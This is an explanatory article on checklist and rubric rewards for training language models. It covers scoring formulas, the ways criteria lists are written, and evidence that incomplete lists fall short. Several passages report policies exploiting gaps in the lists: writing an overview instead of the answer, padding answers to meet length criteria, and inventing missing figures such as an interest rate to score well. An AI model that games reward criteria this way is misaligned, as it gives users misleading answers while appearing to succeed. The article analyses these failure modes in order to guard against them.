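# Checklists as rewards for language models, and why the list of criteria cannot be completed

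## What is a checklist reward?

A checklist reward scores a language model's answers during training on tasks that have no answer key. People, or more often another language model, write a list of what a good answer to each task must do. A separate model then checks each answer against the list, item by item. A formula combines the results into a single score, and training pushes the model towards answers that score higher. Researchers have tried the method on medical questions, scientific explanations and instructions with many parts.

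### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of every possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole reply as the action. The *reward* is the reply's numerical score. Training works by trial and error. The policy writes several replies, an outside procedure scores them, and a small change to the model's internal weights makes the better-scoring replies more likely next time. This doesn't require an example of a perfect reply, but it does require a source of scores, and the policy will drift towards whatever raises them.

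A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as sampling a group of answers to one prompt and computing a baseline from the group's scores. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely and those below it become less likely, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer scores the same.

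*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler alternative, DPO, which needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It trains the policy to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model.

GRPO needs a number for each answer and DPO needs a ranking of two. A checklist can supply either.

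### Where scores come from

For chat models the traditional source is human preference. People look at two answers and pick one, many thousands of times over, and developers fit a *reward model* to their choices: a network that gives any answer a single score, with no stated criteria. Rafailov and colleagues set out the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

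$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the scores are equal, each answer should be chosen half the time. With a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer should be chosen about 88% of the time. The score doesn't include the reason for it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) complained in *Constitutional AI* that this kind of training typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and that even when developers publish them, nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect.

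A cheaper grader is a general-purpose language model prompted to mark answers, called the *judge* or, in many papers, the verifier. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the common set-ups, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or marks a single answer on a scale such as 1 to 5, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer. Judges have known biases towards long answers and their own output, and they do badly on problems they could not have solved themselves.

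In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) observed that language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow (does this text contain an apology?) than when they must rate an answer against a long policy document. That observation is much of the case for checklists, but accuracy on narrow questions still depends on the model. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest model they tried got such questions right 44% of the time on average, and the largest 94%.

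Some tasks can be graded without relying on opinion. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the computer runs the model's code on known inputs and checks the outputs. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned score. But it only works when there is something to check the reply against, and a request like "explain this diagnosis to a worried parent" has no single correct answer.

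### From verdicts to a number

Checklists are an attempt to regain some certainty by replacing one big question that has no certain answer with many small ones. A *criterion* is one stated property that an answer either has or lacks, such as "handles empty input". A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one task, usually with a weight for each. A *checklist* is a rubric whose criteria are all yes-or-no questions. Usage varies, and some papers call a single criterion a rubric.

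The standard way to turn the verdicts into a reward is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that the result falls between 0 and 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this form:

$$r(s,a)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,R(s,a,c_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $s$ is the instruction, $a$ is the answer, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $c_j$ in a list of $k$ criteria. The judge's verdict $R(s,a,c_j)$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a task with seven criteria and a task with twenty.

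Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has three things to include, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and one fault to avoid, with a penalty weight of 4. The model's answer warns about bleeding and lists the danger signs but does not suggest an alternative.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | yes | 5 |
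| Names a safer painkiller to ask a doctor about | 3 | no | 0 |
| Lists the signs of internal bleeding | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Avoids telling the user to stop the warfarin | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Total | 14 | | 11 |

The reward is 11/14, about 0.79. The penalty row follows the convention of Gunjal and colleagues, who phrase each pitfall in positive form ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. As a side effect, a blank reply would score 4/14, about 0.29, because it also avoids telling the user to stop the warfarin.

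### When every criterion has to hold

Is 0.79 a good mark? For an essay, perhaps. For a user with a headache who still does not know what to take, the missing item may be the one that mattered, and a program that handles 79% of its inputs is a broken program. *RLAC* (2025), a paper on training models for free-form tasks, therefore starts from a stricter objective. It writes $C(s)$ for the set of all criteria that belong to instruction $s$, and counts an answer as correct only if the answer meets every one of them:

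$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\prod_{c\in C(s)}R(s,a,c)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the two $\mathbb{E}$s average over instructions and over the policy's answers to them. The $\prod$ multiplies the verdicts. Since each verdict is 0 or 1, a single failure makes the product 0. If $C(s)$ contains only the table's four rows, the warfarin answer scores 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

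With positive weights and the same list, the product and the weighted sum both give 1 exactly when the answer meets every criterion. But suppose GRPO samples sixteen answers to a hard prompt and every one misses at least one criterion. The product gives all sixteen a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The weighted sum can still give a near miss a higher reward than a much worse answer, which pushes the policy towards the near miss. However, it can also reward answers that fail.

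Researchers sometimes want both. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a checklist so that an answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a "yes" on every item. The method then trains on something softer: a judge scores each item from 0 to 100, a weighted average combines the scores, and the averages decide which of two answers DPO should treat as the better one. The strict version says what the trainers want and the weighted version is what the policy gets to learn from. (Weighted sums and products are also only two of the ways to combine verdicts.)

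Programmers have used checklists of this kind for decades in the form of unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the known output. A suite of unit tests is a checklist in which each test is a criterion and a computer does the scoring. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests check that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55. Lambert describes two ways of scoring such a suite, which match the two formulas. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the code scores 1 only if every test passes, which is the product over the listed tests. Under partial credit, its score is the fraction of tests passed, which is the weighted sum with equal weights.

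A reward for matching a single known answer is a checklist with one criterion. If $k=1$, $w_1=1$, and the criterion is "the final answer is 77", the weighted sum becomes a right-or-wrong reward. Gunjal and colleagues use this to show that rewards from checkable answers are a special case of rewards from rubrics. With one criterion, the product equals the weighted sum, so strict and lenient scoring give the same reward. Mathematics problems with a numerical answer are easy to train on partly because of this.

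In all these cases, the trainer lists the criteria, checks each one, and rewards the combined result. This procedure is called *enumerative verification*.

### Where the idea came from

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement. An early step in language-model training was Constitutional AI in 2022, for which Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten general principles, had a model judge which of two answers better fitted a principle, and trained a reward model on the results. They used the same short list for every prompt. Mu and colleagues objected in 2024 that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what harm is. They broke the desired behaviour into small true-or-false statements ("contains a short apology", "is judgmental")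 and added a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts directly to the reward, but their rules still covered types of request, not individual prompts. Lists for single prompts appeared at about the same time, first to test models. Chen and colleagues date one such method, TICK, to 2024, and HealthBench, in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each medical conversation, to 2025. Later in 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* used prompt-specific lists as the training reward itself, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* generated checklists for 130,000 instructions. Wolfe doubts that any one paper deserves the credit, because judge prompts gradually grew more detailed until they were rubrics.

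### The list and the task

The $k$ criteria in the weighted sum are the ones somebody wrote down, while $C(s)$ contains every criterion the answer has to satisfy, written or not. For the sum of the primes below 20, the two sets are the same if the number is all anyone wants. For the Fibonacci function, $C(s)$ is infinite because `fib(n)` has to be correct for every whole number $n$, and the suite tests only three of these criteria. Lambert's sample solution passes all three, but it calls itself twice at every step, so computing `fib(50)` takes about 40 billion calls. Whether that is a failure depends on a criterion about speed, which the suite does not contain.

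A four-line function with a precise mathematical definition is about as easy a case as programming offers. For open-ended tasks, *RLAC* argues that $C(s)$ can be extremely large or even unbounded, and it trains a second model to look for a criterion that the answer fails. Ordinary checklist training uses only the part of $C(s)$ that somebody managed to list. What does a policy learn when $C(s)$ cannot be written down in full, and what can its trainers do about it?

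## How are lists of criteria written, and how good are they?

Researchers usually have a language model write the lists they train on, because people are too slow. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* needed lists for 130,000 instructions, which would take one person about 65 years of full-time work at one hour per list. The quality of the reward is therefore limited by how well a model can list what an answer needs before seeing the policy's answer. The methods differ mainly in what they give the model before it writes the list.

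### From the instruction alone

The simplest method is to show a model the instruction and ask for a checklist. The criteria read naturally, but the model has only the instruction to work from. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* warns that such a list may just restate the instruction as questions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe a related problem: criteria written from the question alone become generic or lose touch with what answers actually contain. Restating the instruction covers nearly everything for a request like "make a sentence with 'dense'", but few requests are that simple.

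### From sample answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a criterion as anything whose absence would make an answer fail. Four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (learned internal values), first answer the instruction, producing answers of varying quality. A model with 72 billion parameters then reads these answers, lists all the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers applied this method to real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and named the result WildChecklists.

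One user had asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. The generated checklist, slightly shortened, was this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains how dyspraxia affects incident command | 100 |
| Has a logical flow of information | 90 |
| Covers several ways in which dyspraxia has an effect | 80 |
| Contains no irrelevant information | 75 |
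| Is concise | 75 |

None of the five items on the list covers whether the claims about dyspraxia are true. A fluent answer with invented symptoms could get a "yes" on all of them, unless the judge takes the first item to require accuracy.

The researchers also added the same criterion to every list, with the maximum weight. It requires the answer to address the request directly, without padding, in a suitable tone. They added it because the trained models in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, and none of the generated criteria had reliably caught that.

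Some criteria are better checked by code than by a judge model, because language models are bad at tasks such as counting letters. The method therefore has a model write a short program for any criterion that a program can check exactly. For "Does the text contain any Arabic?", the model writes a Python function that looks for characters in the Arabic ranges. "Does the course outline include two mid-term exams and a final?" is left to the judge, since there are many ways to phrase it. To encourage caution, the prompt describes the alternative to code as a cheap and reliable human expert, although it is really the judge model. Where a program exists, its result counts as 0 or 100, and the method averages it with the judge's score. Programs can also be wrong. In one published example, where the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a garbled string containing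 a few Spanish words, while the judge gave it zero.

Sample answers seem to improve the lists overall, but it is unclear whether they improve coverage, meaning how much of what matters in a task the criteria check. The researchers compared the two methods by hand on 50 easy instructions and preferred the lists based on sample answers 56% of the time, against 38% for lists written from the instruction alone. They also rated the lists based on sample answers higher for comprehensiveness, 82 to 74. When GPT-4o repeated the comparison on 500 instructions, it also preferred those lists overall but rated them lower for comprehensiveness, 65 to 69. The comparison by hand used too few instructions to settle the disagreement about coverage.

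### From a reference answer

A list of criteria can check facts only if somebody puts those facts in it. Gunjal and colleagues do this by giving the model that writes the criteria a reference answer along with the question. They prompt it for 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall, and each worded so that a reader without expertise could check it.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The generated rubric therefore has an essential criterion, with the top weight of 5, for recommending about 150. A judge with no medical knowledge can check that. But if the reference is wrong, the criterion is wrong too, and an answer that gives reasons for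 a different dose loses the points.

References can also contain little information. In a chemistry example, the reference is one sentence, which says that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The generated rubric still has seven criteria, most of them based on the question and the model's own knowledge. One is about explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word copied from the question and presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Across roughly 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science, the lists average 7.5 criteria. This is very close to the minimum the prompt allowed, which suggests that the models wrote criteria more to reach that minimum than to cover the topic.

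### From several models at once

Different models miss different criteria, so some researchers combine lists from several models. Li and colleagues built RubricHub, a set of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, independently write criteria, guided by a sample response and principles such as "one criterion should assess one thing". A second step merges their lists, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. Finally, a model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds harder criteria that separate an exceptional answer from an excellent one. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a criterion about handling an edge case without slowing down on long inputs.

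The finished lists average more than 30 criteria per question in writing and medicine. Even a strong model with 235 billion parameters scores only about 0.6 on them, so models still have room to improve. Each stage raised the scores of models trained on the lists.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a similar merging step for questions about images, but choose more carefully how each criterion is checked. Each criterion has a tag. If the tag names a type of value, such as a time, a list or a position in the image, a language model extracts that value from the answer and ordinary code compares it with the target. A judge checks all other criteria. The extracting model is not given the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. The researchers also forbid having a model decide whether the answer correctly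 places a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle, and then using code to confirm that the model output "true", because that would make a judgement look like a measurement.

### From the answer itself

All these methods write the list before the policy answers. *FActScore* (2023), a method for measuring factual accuracy in long texts, draws its list from the answer. A model splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker looks up each one in a knowledge source. If $F(a)$ is the set of atomic facts in answer $a$, the score is

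$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{\text{number of facts in }F(a)\text{ that the source supports}}{|F(a)|}$$

This score is again the weighted sum, with equal weights. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic facts. An encyclopaedia supports the birthplace and the year but contradicts the number of prizes, which was two, so the score is 2/3.

This would catch the invented symptoms in the dyspraxia answer. But the method measures only precision, the share of a text's claims that are correct, and not recall, the share of the claims it should contain that are there. A text consisting only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" scores a perfect 1. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the method's assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never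 contradicts itself. These assumptions are more reasonable for a fact like a birthplace than for a medical recommendation.

### What expert lists cost

The alternative is to have people who know the subject write the criteria. The best-known attempt is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues report that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,000 clinician-written criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Each criterion has a positive or negative point value. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each targets one specific expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending the patient to urgent care when needed.

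Most of this work cannot be reused for other conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it used, 85% were each specific to one conversation. The rest were consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations. Physicians had also graded 29,511 model answers against 34 consensus criteria, so other researchers can test whether a judge model agrees with doctors.

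The rubrics in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) took even more work to write. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The tree starts with a broad requirement, such as "the core contributions have been reproduced", and splits it into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in a total of 8,316 individually gradable items. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

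Using the lists also takes a lot of time or money. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours. A judge model graded one for about $66, but at that price, scoring the sixteen answers GRPO might sample for a single task would cost over $1,000.

PaperBench comes close to a complete list of criteria. Starace and colleagues designed its trees of requirements so that meeting every item below a requirement means meeting that requirement. They can do this because a published paper already states which experiments to run and what results to expect. They still had to add notes from the papers' authors to clarify what the papers left vague.

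Nobody has fixed the contents of a medical conversation in advance, and experts disagree on how long the list of criteria should be. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, physicians found that short lists missed core content and long ones spread attention over minor details. Most of the benchmark's cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, about three times HealthBench's average.

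Lists written by experts also contain mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. A language model did most of the comparison, with manual checks. The guidelines supported about 89% of the clinical criteria, but 28 criteria (about 3%) contradicted them. Such errors matter more in training than in an exam, because the model would be rewarded for giving the wrong advice in each of those cases.

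### How much worse are model-written lists?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and kept pairs that are hard to judge. In many, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident, or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most of the merged lists have only four to six items.

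Each judge model then chose between the answers with no list, with a list it had generated from the instruction, and with the human list. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human choice.

| Judge | No list | Own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

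Replacing DeepSeek-v3.2's own list of criteria with the human one adds 27 percentage points. The gain ranges from 22 to 28 points across the seven judges tested, including the stronger models.

Longer lists help little. One generation method averaged 4.4 criteria per task and matched 35% of the human criteria, while another averaged 13.2 and matched 40%. Generating more lists and pooling them did not help either. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with two criteria drawn at random from the human list, compared with 58% with its own full list.

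The 27-point gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the pairs in this test were selected to mislead judges. Zhang and colleagues also label a generated criterion a "hallucination" if it matches nothing on the human list, and by that measure between 54% and 76% of generated criteria are hallucinations. But the human lists were meant to contain only core requirements, so a sensible criterion that the annotators left out would also count as a hallucination. *Rubricon* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same answers with a generated list and an expert list, then checking whether the two lists rank the answers in the same order.

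Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a bad list can be worse than no list. They tested two judges on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a larger set of human preferences from chatbot conversations. The figures are again percentages of correct choices.

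| Source of the list | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Instruction alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Instruction and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| The same, then refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges scored more than ten points lower on both benchmarks with lists written from the instruction alone than with no list. When the lists were also based on sample answers, the judges regained most of those points, but they did better than with no list in only one of the four pairings of judge and benchmark.

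The last row shows the researchers' own method. It starts from eight sample answers, and whenever more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits that criterion into finer ones. The method discards duplicates and any criterion that favours a much weaker model's answers, then reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree with one another. On JudgeBench, the average list grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The method works best with samples from two strong models. Replacing one with a small model cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.3% to 60.3%.

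On RubricBench, though, lists written from the instruction alone helped all seven judges, by 19 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 and by roughly 2 to 7 points for the other six. The most likely explanation is the choice of pairs. RubricBench contains many long, polished, wrong answers, and almost any list will make a judge focus less on the polish. In JudgeBench, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so polish is less likely to mislead the judge, and a generic list mostly adds noise.

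Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, found that lists generated with a reference answer trained a model about as well as the physicians' own lists. This still fits the other findings fairly well, because the weak lists in these tests came from models that saw only the instruction, and a good reference answer supplies much of what the instruction leaves out.

### What the models leave out

In RubricBench, the gap between model-written and human-written lists is largest in safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in about 25% of the safety pairs with its own lists and 91% with human lists. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to criteria for when an answer should decline the request, which the human lists include and models rarely propose.

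Models also tend to write criteria as if the task were possible. One user asked for Java code to convert any SQL query into a MongoDB query, handling "all the cases". That isn't realistic, and the human-written list includes a criterion that the answer should say so. The model-written list instead has criteria for particular libraries and design patterns that the user never mentioned. Under that list, an answer that falsely claims to handle everything scores higher than one that explains the limits and converts a sensible subset.

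Missing information causes the same reversal. Another user's entire prompt was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The question can't be answered without an interest rate, and the human-written list gives credit for asking for one. The model-written list checks the arithmetic, so a response that makes up a 3% rate and calculates correctly scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

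Human annotators also write criteria for things that users expect but do not state. Models more often write unnecessary criteria. In one sample, 18% of the model-written criteria got the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10% of the human-written ones.

An answer meets a *presence criterion* by including something and an *absence criterion* by avoiding a fault. Absence criteria are also scarcer. About 30% of the HealthBench criteria counted in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to avoid. In the two collections by Gunjal and colleagues, pitfalls make up only 13% and 15% of the criteria, and some of those describe omissions, since the prompt suggests beginning a pitfall with "Does not mention". Removing the pitfalls made no difference to the trained model's score. The researchers suspect that the pitfalls were too vague to matter, because writing a good one requires predicting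 how a particular model will go wrong on a particular question.

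## How are criteria drawn from human preferences?

People can often tell which of two answers is better before they can say why. Some researchers therefore collect pairs of answers in which somebody has picked a winner, and have a model work out criteria that would explain the picks. People can read and edit these criteria, which they can't do with what an ordinary reward model learns from the same data. A judge can then apply the criteria to new answers.

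The reason inferred for a choice may not be the annotator's real one. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,000 choices that annotators had explained in writing. Its method, which did not use those explanations, picked out about four differences between the answers in each pair. At least one matched the annotator's stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random. A perfect match was unlikely, since written reasons are often brief and people are not very good at explaining their own choices.

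### From a pair of answers to a list

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues give a model an instruction, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and ask it for criteria that distinguish the two answers. They call this contrastive generation. The model first extracts the instruction's explicit requirements as "hard rules". It then notes concrete ways the preferred answer is better and rewrites each as a general principle, without particular facts or names.

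In one example, the instruction is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both satisfy the hard rule that the sentence must be negative, so that rule doesn't separate them. Comparing them adds the principle that the answer should preserve the original meaning while negating it, which does separate them. A model that saw only the instruction could easily have missed this principle.

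Next, a judge reads the finished list and both answers and picks a winner. If it picks the rejected answer, the researchers discard the list. The final collection covers about 35,700 instructions. Liu and colleagues use it to train one model to write lists from the instruction alone, without a pair of answers, and another to judge answers with those lists.

Reward models, rather than people, supplied many of the preferences in this collection. They ranked the answers to the science and medical questions, so the criteria for those questions explain the reward models' choices.

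The filter also has a weakness, which the warfarin question from earlier can illustrate. Suppose answer A is 220 words long, warns about bleeding and names a safer painkiller. Answer B is 40 words long and says that ibuprofen is fine with food. A person picks A, and a model proposes two criteria:

- "Warns that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding" (sound)
- "Gives a long and detailed explanation" (spurious)

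A judge using either criterion would pick A, so checking this pair cannot distinguish them. The filter also tests the list as a whole, so a bad criterion can survive because the others lead the judge to the right answer. The ban on particular facts favours the spurious criterion about length, which is general enough to stay as it is. The warning about bleeding has to be rewritten as something like "identifies serious risks", which only helps if the judge already knows the risk.

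### Testing criteria on a whole dataset

A criterion that explains one choice by accident should fail on other choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use this to compress a whole set of preferences into a few principles. Constitutional AI starts with principles and produces preferences, and their method runs in the opposite direction. It looks for the list $c$, with at most $n$ principles, that best reproduces the original choices:

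$$\max_{c}\;\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows the list.

A model proposes principles for each pair of answers. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". The method discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

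Would this catch the criterion about length? Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer on 5,115 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The principle was relevant to 97.1% of pairs and matched the user's choice in 57.1% of those. The table scales these results to 1,000 pairs and adds invented figures for the warning about bleeding.

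| Criterion | Relevant pairs | Correct | Incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Is overly lengthy | 971 | 554 | 417 | +137 |

The filter would keep the spurious criterion and discard the sound one, which is never wrong but applies to too few pairs. Findeis and colleagues present such results as a way to find biases in preference data, and they warn that a principle can match people's choices without having caused them. Several lists may also explain the same data equally well. Anyone who used the filtered list as a reward without reading it would reward the policy for padding its responses.

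A better check is to hold length constant. Movva and colleagues estimate how much each feature matters with a logistic regression:

$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma x)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly answer $a_1$ shows the feature than $a_2$ does, and $x$ is the difference in word count. The regression estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If people pick detailed answers only because they are long, $\gamma$ accounts for the preference and $\beta$ falls towards zero.

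This would catch the spurious criterion in the example, but only because somebody already suspected length. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold type still raise an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points when length is held constant. The regression doesn't show whether this formatting helps readers or merely impresses them.

Some clear preferences make bad criteria. In the LMArena data, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Lists written by models already tend to lack criteria for when to decline, and lists drawn from the LMArena preferences could penalise declining. But a preference is easier to correct once it is stated in words. Movva and colleagues used the preference against refusals to find and relabel harmful examples, which improved safety on a benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance.

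### Removing duplicates

Criteria from many pairs also repeat one another. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers describe a method called Auto-Rubric that deals with this directly. For each pair, a model writes criteria, checks whether they reproduce the choice, and revises them up to ten times if they don't. The method then turns each set of criteria into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects sets whose vectors point in different directions. It does this by maximising the *coding rate*:

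$$\mathcal{C}=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}E^{\top}E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the $m$ selected vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which the researchers set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single item gives a coding rate of about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate, such as a second "is concise", leaves the rate at 0.80, so selecting it gains nothing. Adding an unrelated item, whose vector is at right angles to the first, raises the rate to about 1.10.

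The selection stopped improving after 70 pairs, with about 60 candidate criteria, which a model then organised under five headings. Xie and colleagues conclude that the remaining data mostly repeats the same principles. That may be true of broad principles such as clarity and accuracy, but a criterion as broad as "accuracy" would leave out the specific warning about bleeding, and the judge would again have to supply the medical knowledge. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to multimodal models.

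### Training the writer and the judge in turn

OpenRubrics trains its list writer to imitate lists that passed the filter. Rubric-ARM, introduced by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, goes further and rewards the writer when its list leads a judge to the right choice. The writer produces a list from an instruction. The judge then uses the instruction and the list to pick one of two answers. The reward is 1 if the pick matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise.

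Training both models at once would be unstable, because each would be learning from the other as it changed. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the writer fixed while they train the judge with GRPO, then keep the judge fixed while they train the writer, and repeat. Training the writer first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because an untrained judge gives the writer unreliable rewards. The judge also receives a reward for addressing every criterion before it decides, and removing that reward lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

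In one test case, a user described the horrors of war and then asked whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's list of criteria began with a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly. Another trained judge wrongly preferred an answer about armed conflict.

However, the reward depends only on the final pick. A list that favours detail earns the full reward whenever the preferred answer is also the more detailed one. The weights can be wrong too. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a similar writer for supportive conversations, points out that this kind of reward makes the list favour the preferred reply but doesn't ensure sensible weights. It adds a requirement that the kind of support most prominent in the preferred reply should get the highest weight.

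*Generative reward models* are language models that write out their reasoning about the answers before giving a verdict. Many learn to do this from preference data, and they don't need a separate list of criteria. Their criteria usually stay implicit in the reasoning and can change from one pair of answers to the next. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a generative reward model called RM-R1 that writes its own rubric as part of its reasoning.

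### How well do the criteria predict new choices?

Xu and colleagues compared these approaches on ten tests in which a judge picks the better answer. The table gives the average accuracy and the result on one of the ten, HelpSteer3, whose preferences come from human annotators. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Size | Average of ten tests | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, writing its own list, no extra training | 8 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
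| RRM (generative reward model) | 7 | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| RM-R1 (generative reward model) | 7 | 61.7 | 65.2 |
| OpenRubrics | 8 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 8 | 74.8 | 69.8 |
| RM-R1, larger version | 32 | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not public | 78.5 | 70.6 |

Among the small models, training on criteria drawn from preferences raises scores over the untrained model by about 16 points on average, but by only 8 on HelpSteer3. Several of the ten tests check whether an answer follows explicit constraints, where hard rules are especially useful. On preferences about creative and other writing, which none of the compared models had trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%, OpenRubrics 60.3% and the smaller RM-R1 59.8%.

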